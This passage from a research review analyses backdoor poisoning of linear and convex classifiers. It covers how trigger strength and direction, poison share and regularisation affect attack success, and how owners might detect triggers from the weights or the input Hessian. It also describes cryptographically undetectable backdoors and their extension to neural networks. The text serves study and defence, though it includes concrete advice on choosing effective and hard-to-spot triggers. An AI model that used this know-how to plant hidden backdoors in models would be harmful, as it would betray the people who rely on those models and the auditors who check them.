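Real classes differ from each other, and a trigger has to overcome that difference. Flynn and colleagues added this difference to the model. An input with label y is normally distributed around yμ, so the two class means are on opposite sides of the origin, and both classes have the same covariance matrix C. The attacker poisons the −1 class as before.

The theory builds on an earlier theorem about convex classifiers trained on Gaussian classes. In the high-dimensional limit, the trained weights behave like a random vector with a known mean and spread. Five numbers determine both, and a computer can find them in seconds by solving a system of equations. Two of them measure how strongly the clean and the poisoned examples influence the weights, two describe the curvature of the loss and the noise, and the fifth describes how much including an example in the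 training set changes its score.

The results depend on three properties of the trained classifier. The class weight h_μ = w·μ measures how strongly it responds to the real difference between the classes. The trigger weight h_v = w·v measures its response to the trigger. The third is the standard deviation σ of its scores within a class. They give

clean accuracy = Φ(h_μ / σ)

attack success = Φ((α_test · h_v − h_μ) / σ)

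where α_test is the trigger strength in use and α remains the strength in training.

Most of the results also assume that the trigger is nearly at right angles to the class difference, and remains so when C acts on either vector. This holds for a random direction in high dimensions. Flynn and colleagues argue that it is also reasonable for a small patch, since attackers don't design patches to resemble either class. The theorem about trained weights also requires a strictly convex loss. Logistic regression and the ridge classifier meet this condition, but the SVM does not, because its hinge loss is piecewise linear.

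### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

For squared loss the trigger weight has a closed form. Assume many samples per feature, a negligible penalty, a class mean of length 1, a variance of 1 along the class mean and φ = 0.05. If the clean data have variance s² along the trigger, then

h_v = 0.145α / (2s² + 0.0975α²)

For small α, the trigger weight grows in proportion to α because a stronger trigger gives each poisoned example more influence. For large α, the squared term in the denominator dominates and the weight falls roughly as 1/α, because a large trigger needs only a small weight to give the poisoned examples the required score of about 1.

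The trigger weight peaks where the two terms of the denominator are equal, at α² = 20.5s². The peak is near α = 4.5 for a variance of 1 and near α = 1.4 for a variance of 0.1, where the trigger weight is about three times as high. The table also shows attack success when the trigger used after training always has strength 4.

| Training strength α | Trigger weight, s² = 1 | Attack success | Trigger weight, s² = 0.1 | Attack success |
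|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 35% | 0.49 | 99.9% |
| 1.4 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.52 | 99.9% |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 65% | 0.30 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 51% | 0.15 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 34% | 0.07 | 35% |

Without a trigger, this classifier would mislabel 16% of negative inputs. An attacker who trains with strength 20 but can apply only strength 4 afterwards therefore does about as badly as one who trained with strength 1.

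The trigger weight also peaks and then falls under logistic regression, which does not penalise scores above 1 as squared loss does, so that penalty cannot be the only cause of the decline. Flynn and colleagues proved this by combining two limits. First, the ridge penalty bounds the length of the weight vector, because beyond a certain length the training objective would be worse than with all weights at zero. Second, the log loss of an example flattens as its margin grows, so a poisoned example that the classifier already fits well has almost no effect on the weights. Together, these limits keep the margin of the poisoned examples from growing faster than log α. The trigger weight is the sum of the clean and poisoned margins, divided by α, so it shrinks at least as fast as (log α)/α.

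The decline depends on the attacker being unable to strengthen the trigger at test time. If the trigger has the same strength α at test time as in training, the shift α·h_v in the closed form keeps rising with α, so a stronger trigger is always better for the attacker. The result therefore matters mainly for triggers of limited size, such as stickers and image patches.

A larger poison share raises the trigger weight when the trigger is weak, but can lower it when the trigger is very strong. The class weight falls in both cases because more of the negative examples have the wrong label. In the example with s² = 1 and α = 20, raising φ from 0.05 to 0.2 leaves the trigger weight almost unchanged at 0.07, but the attack does slightly better because the class weight is smaller.

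### Why clean accuracy rises with the trigger

As in the two-feature example, mislabelled negatives reduce the class weight unless the classifier can fit them using the trigger, which is easier when the training trigger is stronger. In the closed form, h_μ rises from 0.45 at α = 0 to 0.485 at α = 20.

A larger class weight does not by itself make a classifier more accurate, because scaling up all the weights does not change its predictions. With many samples per feature, nearly all the variation in scores comes from the class and trigger directions. Once the trigger weight is small, h_μ and σ rise together, so accuracy stays the same. The classical limit therefore cannot explain a lasting gain in accuracy.

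In the proportional regime σ² has another component, the noise floor. It comes from all the small errors in the weights, and it does not grow with h_μ. A classifier with a larger class weight then stands out better against the noise. The noise floor also falls as α grows, because badly fitted examples add the most noise to the weights. With a class mean of length 1, variance 1 in every direction, φ = 0.05 and a negligible penalty, the formulas give these clean accuracies:

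| Training strength α | Many samples per feature | Two samples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 69.3% |
| 4.5 | 82.7% | 70.1% |
| 20 | 83.9% | 71.5% |

With many samples, accuracy falls while the trigger weight is large, then recovers almost to its starting value. With two samples per feature, accuracy rises throughout.

Flynn and colleagues calculated how large the noise floor would be for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. They fed the mean and covariance of the real images into their equations, with 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, so κ = 0.32. The predicted variance of the scores divides as follows:

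| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Class difference | 79.93% |
| Trigger | 0.46% |
| Overlap of class difference and trigger | −0.05% |
| Noise floor | 19.67% |

(The paper gives the poison share for this calculation as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.) If the noise floor stayed constant at a fifth, a 10% increase in the class weight would raise h_μ/σ by only about 2%, which would take a classifier from 80% accuracy to about 80.4%.

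The proof that the class weight rises with α is complete only for squared loss, where it holds at every strength, up to errors that vanish in the limit. For other convex losses, Flynn and colleagues proved that, with many samples per feature, the classifier approaches the one trained without the poisoned examples as α grows. If μ is also an eigenvector of C, that classifier has a larger class weight than the one trained with α = 0. They did not prove that the class weight rises steadily between those two ends. As support, they showed that a single step of gradient descent from the clean classifier always lowers the class weight.

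### The best direction for a trigger

For squared loss, the trigger weight depends on the trigger direction v only through v·(λI + τC)⁻¹v, and it increases with this quantity. The quantity is largest when v points along the direction in which the clean data vary least. This is the curvature effect again, since the clean data limit the weight more in directions where they vary more, and not at all in directions where they don't vary.

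In the table of training strengths, cutting the variance along the trigger from 1 to 0.1 raises attack success from 43% to 99.9% at α = 1.4. At α = 20 the variance hardly matters, because the trigger is so much larger than the variation in the clean data that the classifier needs little weight along the trigger at either variance.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang et al., 2024) had already identified low-variance directions as the most effective. It derives upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's performance on clean and triggered inputs, for any trigger that adds the same pattern to every input. The bounds apply to finite samples and to a wide range of models, including generative ones. The later theory covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, but it gives the trigger weight itself and shows how it changes with the strength.

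Both results compare triggers of equal length, but length is a poor measure of how noticeable a trigger is. A trigger of strength 4 lies more than 12 standard deviations from the clean data in a direction with variance 0.1, compared with 4 in a direction with variance 1, so a defender who measures the variation in each direction could spot it far more easily. The attacker also needs an estimate of the covariance to find the direction of least variance, although for images a corner that rarely changes is an easy guess.

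### How well the formulas fit

Flynn and colleagues compared their predictions with logistic regression on the airplane and automobile photographs. They poisoned 5% of the images with a 2 × 2 patch in the top left corner, across all three colour channels, and tried 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 in training. The strength at test time was always 0.5, which changes each of the patch's 12 values by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the trigger was fairly faint.

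They also generated artificial images from two Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariance as the photographs. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then fell. The curves for the photographs and the artificial images, averaged over 25 repetitions, were both close to the predictions. This agreement is good evidence that a linear classifier depends mainly on the mean and covariance of the data, which would explain why the Gaussian assumption causes little error here. This is less clear for data with many rare features, such as word counts in emails.

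The ridge regression test used artificial data with 300 features and 5,000 samples, and its results were averaged over eight repetitions. The measured trigger weights matched the formula as the variance along the trigger changed. Purely theoretical curves for κ between 0.2 and 1.1 kept the same shapes, so the peak does not require more samples than features. All these tests used two balanced classes and poisoned samples from only one.

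### Does regularisation help the attacker?

The theoretical and experimental results on regularisation seem to conflict. Flynn and Granziol report that in a setting like MNIST, more regularisation tends to help the attack. In experiments, Cinà and colleagues found that more regularisation weakened the backdoor in all four convex classifiers.

One possible explanation is that Flynn and Granziol's clean data contain no class signal, so the trigger only has to overcome noise. Regularisation shrinks the trigger weight, but it shrinks the noise more, because it acts most strongly on the directions in which the sample happens to vary little. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it could be tested with the formulas of Flynn and colleagues, in which the class mean can be set to zero or any other value.

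The following calculation uses squared loss, two samples per feature, variance 1 in every direction, φ = 0.05 and the same trigger strength in training and use:

| λ | No class signal, α = 3 | Class mean of length 1, α = 3 | Class mean of length 1, α = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 48% | 77% |
| 1 | 69% | 43% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 37% | 88% |

The first two columns of results support the explanation. Without class signal, regularisation raises attack success from 63% to 73%. With class signal and the same trigger, it lowers attack success from 50% to 37% and raises clean accuracy from 70% to 78%. The increase without class signal also depends on the noise. If samples far outnumber features and there is no class signal, the classifier learns only the trigger. Regularisation then shrinks all its weights together, and attack success is 99.9% at every λ.

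But class signal does not always reverse the effect. In the last column the trigger is stronger, and regularisation helps the attacker although the classes differ. Under a very heavy penalty, the weights point along the average of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. Apart from noise, this average is (1 − 2φ)μ + φαv, so the score of a triggered negative is proportional to

φα² − (1 − 2φ)‖μ‖²

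With a class mean of length 1, the second term is 0.9. The first is 0.45 at α = 3 and 2.45 at α = 7. If the first term is smaller than the second, a heavy penalty protects the classifier. If it is much larger, the penalty mostly removes noise that was weakening the attack. In this example, the effect of regularisation reverses at α slightly above 5.

The trigger's position in the experiments of Cinà and colleagues probably also contributed. Their patches sat in a corner that the digits hardly use, where the penalty is the main limit on the trigger weight. With zero variance along the trigger, many samples per feature, a class mean of length 1 and a trigger strength of only 1, the formulas give an attack success of 94% at λ = 0.01 and 21% at λ = 1, a drop of the kind they measured.

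This calculation explains how both findings can be right, but the lack of class signal may not be the whole reason for the disagreement. Real digits do have class signal, and Flynn and Granziol's tests on MNIST broadly agreed with their theory. A direct test would train the same classifier on the same digits at several values of λ, once with a small patch and once with a patch large enough to win the comparison above. If the explanation is right, stronger regularisation should lower attack success for the small patch and raise it for the large one.

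## Readable weights and wide use as reasons for studying linear models

The formulas for high-dimensional data predict how much weight a classifier will put on a trigger, but the owner of a trained linear classifier can read the weights directly. The score is w·x, so raising feature j by one unit changes the score by wⱼ, whatever the other features are. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is therefore w for every input. A digit classifier has one weight per pixel, so the owner can display the weights as an image and look for anything odd.

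### Pictures of the weights

Cinà and colleagues made such images for a linear SVM that separates the digits 7 and 1, trained once on clean data and once on poisoned data. The poisoned SVM had larger weights, with high values in the lower right corner, where the trigger was. A classifier for airplanes and frogs showed the same change. For these colour photographs, they plotted the largest gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel.

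The digit classifier must have both positive and negative weights in the corner. Each digit had its own random patch there, and one patch had to raise the score while the other had to lower it. Pixel values are never negative, so weights of a single sign could not have done both. Anyone looking for a bright spot in the weights should therefore look at their absolute values.

These images show an easy case. The SVM used weak regularization (λ = 0.01), which makes the backdoor easiest to learn. Cinà and colleagues also chose a fixed-position trigger because its effect is easier to see, and they note that a pattern spread over the whole image is harder to spot. In their other experiments, the photograph classifiers were convex heads on AlexNet. If the one shown here was too, its image shows a gradient carried back through the network for one particular airplane, and would differ for another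 airplane.

An owner can also look for the training examples responsible for a prediction. Cinà and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set and used influence functions to find the seven most influential training images for a randomly chosen test image. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simple.

The two-feature example shows why. At t = 1 and λ = 0.01, a little extra weight on a poisoned example changes the score of a triggered negative more than 500 times as much as the same extra weight on a clean one. At λ = 1 the ratio is only about six. At this poison share, a real data set has nine clean images for every poisoned one. The clean images vary a lot, so with a ratio of six some of them could easily reach the top of the list.

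These lists give λ = 0.01 for the complex digit classifier and λ = 0.001 for the simple one, although a smaller λ should make a classifier more complex. If the values are really C (1/λ), the order is right, but the complex classifier then has λ = 100, a value at which a linear SVM mostly resisted a patch of the same size in the 2021 experiments. The lists illustrate the idea, but they don't show at which λ the poisoned images drop out.

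### A check that needs no picture

The weights also allow an exact check, which is a better reason to value them than the images. Suppose the owner of a digit classifier wants to check for any trigger that fits in a 3 × 3 patch. A 28 × 28 image has 676 positions for the patch. At each position, the pattern that raises the score most sets a pixel to 1 where the weight is positive and to 0 where it is negative. The owner can calculate the resulting score for every test image and count how many change class.

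Each pixel contributes to a linear score independently of the others, so the model's owner can find the worst pattern one pixel at a time. They don't have to guess the trigger, as they must when testing settings against a particular patch. Similarly, a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most c can change the score by at most c times the sum of the absolute weights.

The check doesn't show whether a weakness was planted or natural, because a clean classifier may also change its answer when someone draws the right nine pixels in the middle of a digit. An attacker can exploit either kind, so the owner has little need to distinguish them, but an investigator can't use the check alone to establish whether someone tampered with the data.

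### Curvature with respect to the input

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Flynn and Granziol look for the trigger in the input Hessian. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, whereas the Hessian in influence functions is taken with respect to the weights. For the squared loss ½(y − w·x)², differentiating with respect to x gives

gradient = −(y − w·x) w

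Hessian = w wᵀ

The Hessian is the outer product of the weight vector w with itself, so its entry for pixels i and j is wᵢwⱼ. The loss has curvature ‖w‖² along w and none in directions perpendicular to w. The direction of greatest curvature, called the leading direction, is therefore parallel to w. If training has put most of the weight on the trigger, this direction points mainly along the trigger.

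In the two-feature example, the squared length of the weight vector divides between the class feature and the trigger feature. The trigger's share shows how much of the leading direction belongs to it:

| t | λ | w₁ | w₂ | Trigger's share | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 77% | works |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 56% | works |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 9% | fails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 21% | works |
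| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 81% | fails |

The attack with the largest share fails only because its trigger is so weak. In the fourth row, a strong trigger needs little weight, so the attack works even though the leading direction is mostly the ordinary difference between the classes. An owner who looks only at the direction would miss the attack.

Noise can also hide the trigger in the weights. The trigger's share of the weights' squared length is the squared cosine between the weights and the trigger. In the earlier example of random data in the proportional regime, this share falls from 56% with 100 samples per feature to about 1% with two, although the attack still succeeds more often than chance.

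Flynn and Granziol also explain why they don't use the Hessian with respect to the weights. For squared loss, that matrix depends only on the training inputs, so it would be the same if the attacker had added the trigger but left every label correct. A weak trigger on a small share of the data hardly changes it. When they tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, poisoning raised the largest curvature with respect to the weights only slightly, and the largest curvature with respect to the input much more.

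### Removing the leading direction

With ten classes, a linear classifier has ten weight vectors. For squared loss, the input Hessian is the sum of their outer products, so the loss can curve in at most ten directions. One of these directions can then correspond almost entirely to a trigger. Flynn and Granziol found this in their softmax regression test on MNIST, where the trigger was a small cross in the corner. The leading direction of the poisoned model clearly showed the patch, and its second direction looked identical to the leading direction of the clean model.

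MNIST suits this method because it has about 77 training images per pixel, which leaves little noise in the weights. The corners of digit images are also empty, so a patch there stands out even to an owner who has no clean model for comparison.

They then subtracted each input's component along the leading direction before classifying it. They call this a toy example and report that it worked against the trigger and did little harm to ordinary images, as long as the correction was small. A more elaborate version finds the ten pixels with the largest values in the leading direction and blurs the image around them. After blurring, the poisoned model classified 86.8% of the triggered images the same way as the clean model, and it still correctly classified every clean image it had classified correctly before.

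Subtracting the component of an input x along the leading weight direction can't work for a classifier with two classes and a single score. The leading direction is then w/‖w‖, so the subtraction leaves every input with a score of exactly zero. It removes both the trigger and the difference between the classes, because both are in the same vector. Subtraction needs several weight vectors, so that some information about the classes remains after one direction is removed. Blurring could still help in the two-class case, because it changes only a few pixels.

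### Weights that mislead

Features that always occur together make single weights hard to interpret. Flynn and Granziol studied a 2 × 2 trigger patch whose four pixels always appeared together, in a linear regression with one output per digit. When they added the pixels to the model one at a time, the first reduced the mean squared error on the training data from 4.77 to 3.91, and the other three changed it by about 0.0001 or less. By that measure, only the first pixel matters, although all four are part of the trigger.

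Refitting the model with all four pixels instead gave them equal weights. The two models behave almost identically on the training data, since only the sum of the four weights matters when the pixels occur together. For a fixed sum s, a single weight of s has a squared length of s², while four weights of s/4 have a squared length of s²/4, so anything that favours short weight vectors will spread the weight across the pixels. The difference shows only when the pixels are changed separately. The attack succeeded on 98% of test images with all four pixels present, 88% with three, 48% with two and 13% with one.

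When the training set also included correctly labeled images with part of the patch, the full patch succeeded only 40% of the time. A linear score can't represent "all four pixels but not three", because the fourth pixel adds only its own weight.

Correlated features can also hide a trigger. Suppose two features, such as two measures of the same income, are almost equal on all clean data. Weights of 1 and 0 then give nearly the same clean scores as weights of 11 and −10. But if an input's first feature is one unit higher than its second, the second model scores it 10 points higher than the first model does. The unused direction is the difference between the two features, and neither feature looks unused on its own. Large weights of opposite sign are common in weakly regularised models with correlated features, so an auditor who noticed them could easily attribute them to chance.

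A trigger spread over many features leaves small weights. Flynn and Granziol show that the average gradient over the trigger's pixels is the required change in loss divided by the trigger's strength and by its number of pixels. In a linear model, the same formula gives the average weight needed to raise a score. To raise it by 4, a 2 × 2 patch of strength 1 needs an average weight of 1. A pattern that changes all 784 pixels by 0.05 needs an average weight of about 0.1, and those weights are added to the ones used to recognise the digits. In a text classifier, an owner who sorts the vocabulary by weight will notice one nonsense word with a weight of 4, but probably not twenty ordinary words with weights of 0.2 each.

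An RBF kernel SVM has no weight per pixel at all. Its score is a sum of terms aᵢk(x, xᵢ) over the support vectors, where the coefficient aᵢ includes the sign of the label, and the gradient of this score is

2γ Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)

The gradient depends on x, so each input has its own picture. Averaging the pictures can hide the trigger completely. In the earlier RBF example, where one trigger swaps the two classes, the trigger lowers the score of positive inputs and raises that of negative ones by the same amount, so the average gradient along the trigger feature is zero.

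With a convex head, the owner can read every weight exactly but can't interpret it, because the weights apply to the network's internal features.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that access to the weights can be useless even when the trained part of a model is linear. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a fast approximation to an RBF kernel. Each feature has the form

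cos(2π(g·x + b))

where training draws the vector g from a Gaussian distribution and the number b between 0 and 1, and never adjusts either. A linear classifier is then trained on a large number of these features.

The attacker is the company that trains the model. It follows the training procedure exactly, on the client's own data, except when it draws the vectors g. It picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle inside each cosine by some full turns and about a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. All the features change sign together, so the score does too. One trigger can thus swap the two classes, which no single trigger can do to a linear classifier on raw inputs.

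The vectors g lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution Gaussian pancakes. If s has length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the vectors have a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction, including that of s. A search for directions of unusual variance, a common way of finding backdoors, therefore doesn't detect the layers. An auditor who knew s would see them immediately.

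Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. This rules out any efficient test based on the input Hessian. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The proof requires at least one of two lattice problems to be too hard for quantum computers to solve in polynomial time. One is estimating the length of the shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, and the other is finding a full set of nearly shortest independent vectors.

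In 2022 this was a standard assumption, since much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rests on lattice problems. Confidence that such problems are hard has since fallen. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a method, found by an internal Claude model, that solves one of them faster on a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed possible. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) identifies the problem as Module-LWE, which underlies the current American standards, and reports that a group of cryptographers called the method "galactic", meaning that it needs an impractical amount of computation at today's sizes. Jungco's *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (2026) also reports that the standards remain unbroken.

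A faster algorithm would break the proof only if it ran in polynomial time and worked on general lattices, whereas Module-LWE concerns lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack reduces confidence in the assumption but does not settle whether it is true. It also has no practical use for an auditor, because no existing machine can run it.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a small version of this backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, found no significant difference from a clean model. This is limited evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the tests were general and did not search for a hidden direction, and they do not claim that their sizes are cryptographically secure. The trigger was also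 less subtle than the theory suggests. The secret vector changed 87% of the model's answers, and more than 99% after an adjustment, but a random wrong vector changed about 49%. At this scale, almost any shift of that size seems to scramble the classifier, and the secret one does so reliably.

This attacker has much more power than one who only adds examples to a data set, because a poisoner doesn't choose the model's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning alone would probably be detectable, because existing methods find the traces it leaves. Their result therefore shows that an owner who buys a model can't rely on inspecting it, not that poisoned linear classifiers are unreadable. One remedy is for the client to supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them. The backdoor can also be exposed in use, since anyone who sees an input before and after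 the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s. Collins and colleagues add that a log of inputs might reveal the same shift recurring.

A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a backdoor to any model through a component that checks for a digital signature. Anyone who reads the model can find the component, but nobody without the secret key can produce an input that triggers it, so testing the model does not reveal the backdoor. A linear classifier on raw inputs cannot contain such a component, because its weights are the whole model. The calculation with 3 × 3 patches works on the classifier no matter who trained it.

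### How much linear models are used

The other reason Cinà and colleagues give is broad use in industry, but their source offers no figures. For low cost, excellent results and good interpretability, they cite two more papers, one on differentially private learning and one on recommender systems. Both compare simple models with neural networks, which is relevant to the quality of the results, but neither studies how many companies use linear models or how well people understand them.

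The claim that linear models are widely used is still plausible. Lenders, for example, have long built credit scorecards with logistic regression, partly because they may have to explain why they refused someone credit. But the risk of a backdoor depends less on how many companies use a model than on whether an attacker can tamper with its training data and later control its inputs.

Spam filtering meets both conditions. Spammers write the messages, and if the filter learns from users' reports, they can open accounts and report their own messages as legitimate. Peinemann and colleagues used one example to plant a backdoor in a classifier trained on Spambase, which is a data set of this kind. The phishing data they used is also of this kind.

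Credit scoring is harder to poison because the label records whether a borrower repaid, and it comes from the lender's own books. To plant examples with a misleading label, an attacker would have to take out loans that look bad, each with the trigger, and then repay them. A dishonest supplier is the more plausible threat. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources its loan classifier to a company. The company then sells applicants a small change to their application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

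That trigger would fail against a linear classifier that takes the amount as a plain number. If asking for $10,000 more changes the score by 1, asking for $7 more changes it by only 0.0007. The trigger needs a model whose score can change sharply with tiny differences in the amount, such as one with cosine features or a separate feature for the last digits. The linear model's simplicity protects the bank from this trigger even if nobody reads the weights.

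Every attack on a linear model described so far was an experiment on a model the researchers had trained themselves. These experiments show that the attacks work, but not how often criminals try them. The results would matter even if deep networks behaved quite differently. A mail provider that filters spam with logistic regression, for example, would want to know what share of its training data an attacker would have to poison to plant a backdoor in the filter.

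## Mathematical links between convex classifiers and neural networks

A formula for logistic regression applies directly to a spam filter that uses logistic regression, but it applies to a deep network only if part of the network or its training works like a convex classifier. Researchers have given several arguments that this happens, and real networks meet the conditions for some of these arguments much better than for others.

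### Training only the last layer

Most classification networks end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features h(x), and the last layer computes the score w·h(x). If the model's owner freezes the earlier layers and trains only w, with a convex loss and a ridge penalty, the result is a convex classifier whose inputs are the features. Its solution is unique, and influence functions and the backdoor learning slope apply to it as they do to a classifier trained on pixels. The formulas for Gaussian data hold to the extent that the features are approximately Gaussian.

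The trigger, however, is no longer the same shift for every input. Adding αv to the pixels of x changes its features by

d(x) = h(x + αv) − h(x)

which depends on x. In the two-feature example with t = 1, suppose the frozen layers compute four ReLU units:

max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The trigger switches on the third unit for positive inputs and the fourth for negative ones. A head with weights 1, −1, −2 and 2 classifies clean inputs correctly and swaps the two classes when the trigger is present, which no single trigger can do to a linear classifier on raw inputs. If the network lacked the fourth unit, the trigger would change none of the features of a negative input, so no choice of weights could make the trigger change how the head classifies negative inputs. A convex head can therefore be more or less vulnerable than a linear classifier on raw inputs,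 depending on features that its owner did not train.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, describe when the shift is regular enough for the linear picture to apply. They average d(x) over many inputs and argue that a backdoor succeeds when most of the individual shifts point largely along this average. In the image networks they tested, moving the features along the average direction raised the last layer's score for the target class far more than its scores for other classes. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way to repair predictions while a model is running, adds that simple patterns may cause a consistent shift in early layers, whereas more structured ones may do so only in deeper layers.

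Researchers have long used this regularity to explain why backdoors survive when someone reuses a network. *TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of neural backdoor attacks, found that most attacks on a feature extractor work about equally well whatever model the user trains on top. It attributes this to the added model, which is usually simple, often a single fully connected layer, and so responds almost linearly to a shift in the features. An attacker who supplies the extractor can make that shift as regular as they like, but one who can only poison the added model's training data is limited to the shifts that the frozen layers produce.

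The argument fails when the poisoned data also train the earlier layers. If training ends with the last layer at its optimum, the equations of the convex classifier still hold for that layer, given the final features. But the poison also changes those features, in ways the convex theory can't predict.

Granziol measured this effect in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Without the trigger, the average features of the nine other classes lay at distances of 5.1 to 6.2 from those of the target class, and adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8. The network had learned to turn the trigger into a shift in features close to the ordinary difference between each class and the target class. Flynn and colleagues' assumption that the trigger is nearly at right angles to the class difference therefore does not hold for these features.

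### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

A different argument covers networks in which every layer learns, provided that no weight moves far. Let θ stand for all the weights and θ₀ for their values before training. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The right-hand side can depend on x in a complicated way, but it is linear in θ. Training it with squared loss and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² is therefore ridge regression, with g(x) as a list of fixed features, one for each weight.

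A network with ten million weights has ten million such features, but the solution needs only the inner products between them:

k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

This similarity function is the neural tangent kernel. Let K be the matrix of similarities between the n training examples, y their labels and f₀ the untrained network's scores for them. The trained score is then

f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with a = (K + nλI)⁻¹(y − f₀)

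which is kernel ridge regression. With no penalty, gradient descent in small steps leads to the same formula with λ = 0.

The approximation stays accurate when the network is wide. If a network has one hidden layer of m units and outputs their weighted sum divided by √m, each unit's weights affect the output at a rate of about 1/√m. When every unit's weights move by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the m effects add up to a change of about 1, which is enough to fit the labels. As m grows, each unit's weights move less, so the set of units that respond to a given input hardly changes, and neither does g(x). In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, a result that Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, credit to Jacot and colleagues. This result depends on dividing by √m. With other scalings, the features of even infinitely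 wide networks can change during training.

Hayase and Oh used the kernel to design poisoned images. For a network, solving the attacker's two-level problem means differentiating through a long and noisy training run. They replaced the network with kernel regression, whose solution is a formula, and then added the resulting images to the training data of a real network. The task was to tell trucks from deer in about 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the trigger was a faint striped pattern. This table compares attack success on the kernel model and on the network, with ordinary poisoned images in the last column:

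| Poisoned images | Kernel model | Network | Network, ordinary poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 93% | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| 30 | 96% | 91% | 50% |

The designed images were much more effective than ordinary ones, so the kernel captured some of the network's behavior. But it greatly overestimated the effect of one or three images. Some overestimation was to be expected, because Hayase and Oh tuned the images to the kernel model, not the network.

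For these results, Hayase and Oh took the kernel's gradients at the weights reached by training on clean data, whereas the derivation takes them at the initial weights. Attacks using ten images designed with the kernel at the initial random weights succeeded only 11% of the time on the network, and those designed with the infinite-width kernel succeeded 23% of the time, although both sets of images worked on their own kernel models. So the expansion around the initial weights described this network poorly, while the expansion around the clean-trained weights was useful. A plausible reason is that ten images in 8,000 move the weights only slightly from where clean training leaves them. This explanation would not apply if the share of poisoned images were large enough to change the network's features.

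The success of the attack also depends on the kernel. Hayase and Oh repeated the design with the Laplace kernel, which, like the RBF kernel, falls towards zero with distance. With ten poisoned images, the attack reached only 11% success on the training data, against 100% for the neural tangent kernel with one image. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. In a small artificial example, they spread 201 negative points along a line and placed one poisoned point near the middle. The trigger flipped all the negative points under the neural tangent kernel but only one under the Laplace kernel, where the poisoned point hardly affected distant inputs. A kernel SVM with a large γ is local in the same way, so how it responds to poisoning is a poor guide to how a wide network responds.

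### What a network gains by learning features

The kernel model can only reweight the features that the network had at the start. It can't build a new unit that detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how much this omission matters in a model with one extra unit:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The classifier is linear when β = 0. Otherwise, its squared term responds to large values along the direction u. Training fits β, w and c by least squares. The data come from two Gaussian classes, and the attacker adds a trigger to some samples from one class and changes their labels.

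In the linear classifier, the trigger's effect on the score grows with φα² while φ is small, like φt² in the two-feature example. In the model with the extra unit, if u points along the trigger, the squared term of a triggered input is proportional to α². Least squares then makes the size of β proportional to φα², so the effect on the score grows with φα⁴. If φ falls by a factor of 100, the attacker has to make the trigger ten times stronger to keep the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger for the model with the extra unit.

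The following strengths come from Seddik and Seddik's formulas for small poison shares. The clean classifier is 93% accurate, the attack succeeds on 90% of triggered inputs, the trigger is at right angles to the class difference and α counts standard deviations of the clean data along it:

| Poison share φ | Linear classifier | With trigger-detecting unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.01% | 177 | 15.8 |

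The unit doesn't raise the highest success rate the attacker can reach as φ shrinks. That rate is about 98% here for both models, and clean accuracy barely changes in either.

Seddik and Seddik chose the direction u in advance to match the trigger as well as possible, which favours the attacker. They report that when gradient descent also learns u, its overlap with the trigger is between 60% and 95% of the maximum. If u is random and fixed, its squared overlap with the trigger averages 1/p of the maximum, where p is the number of input features. In high dimensions, the unit is then useless to the attacker and the model behaves like a linear classifier. The same is true of a wide network whose weights barely move.

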